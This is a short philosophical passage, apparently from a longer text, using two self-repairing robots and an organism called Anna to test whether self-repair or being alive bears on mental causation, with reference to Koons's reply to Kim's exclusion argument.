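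Suppose that both robots' batteries run low on the same afternoon. The same voltages pass through the same kinds of circuit, and both robots walk to their panels. It is very hard to believe that "low battery" causes the first robot's walk but not the second's, because the difference would lie in who changed their parts the night before, which affects none of the currents that afternoon. If the state is a cause in both robots, self-repair is not what makes it one, and if it is a cause in neither, self-repair is not enough to make it one.

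Koons would probably say that both robots are accidental unities, because their motors and chips have the same powers outside the robots, whereas Anna's parts get their powers from her. This is consistent, and it explains why he would treat Anna differently from a machine that could repair itself. But his answer to Kim then depends on whether neurons and molecules get their powers from the animal they belong to, and the fact that the animal is alive does not settle that.
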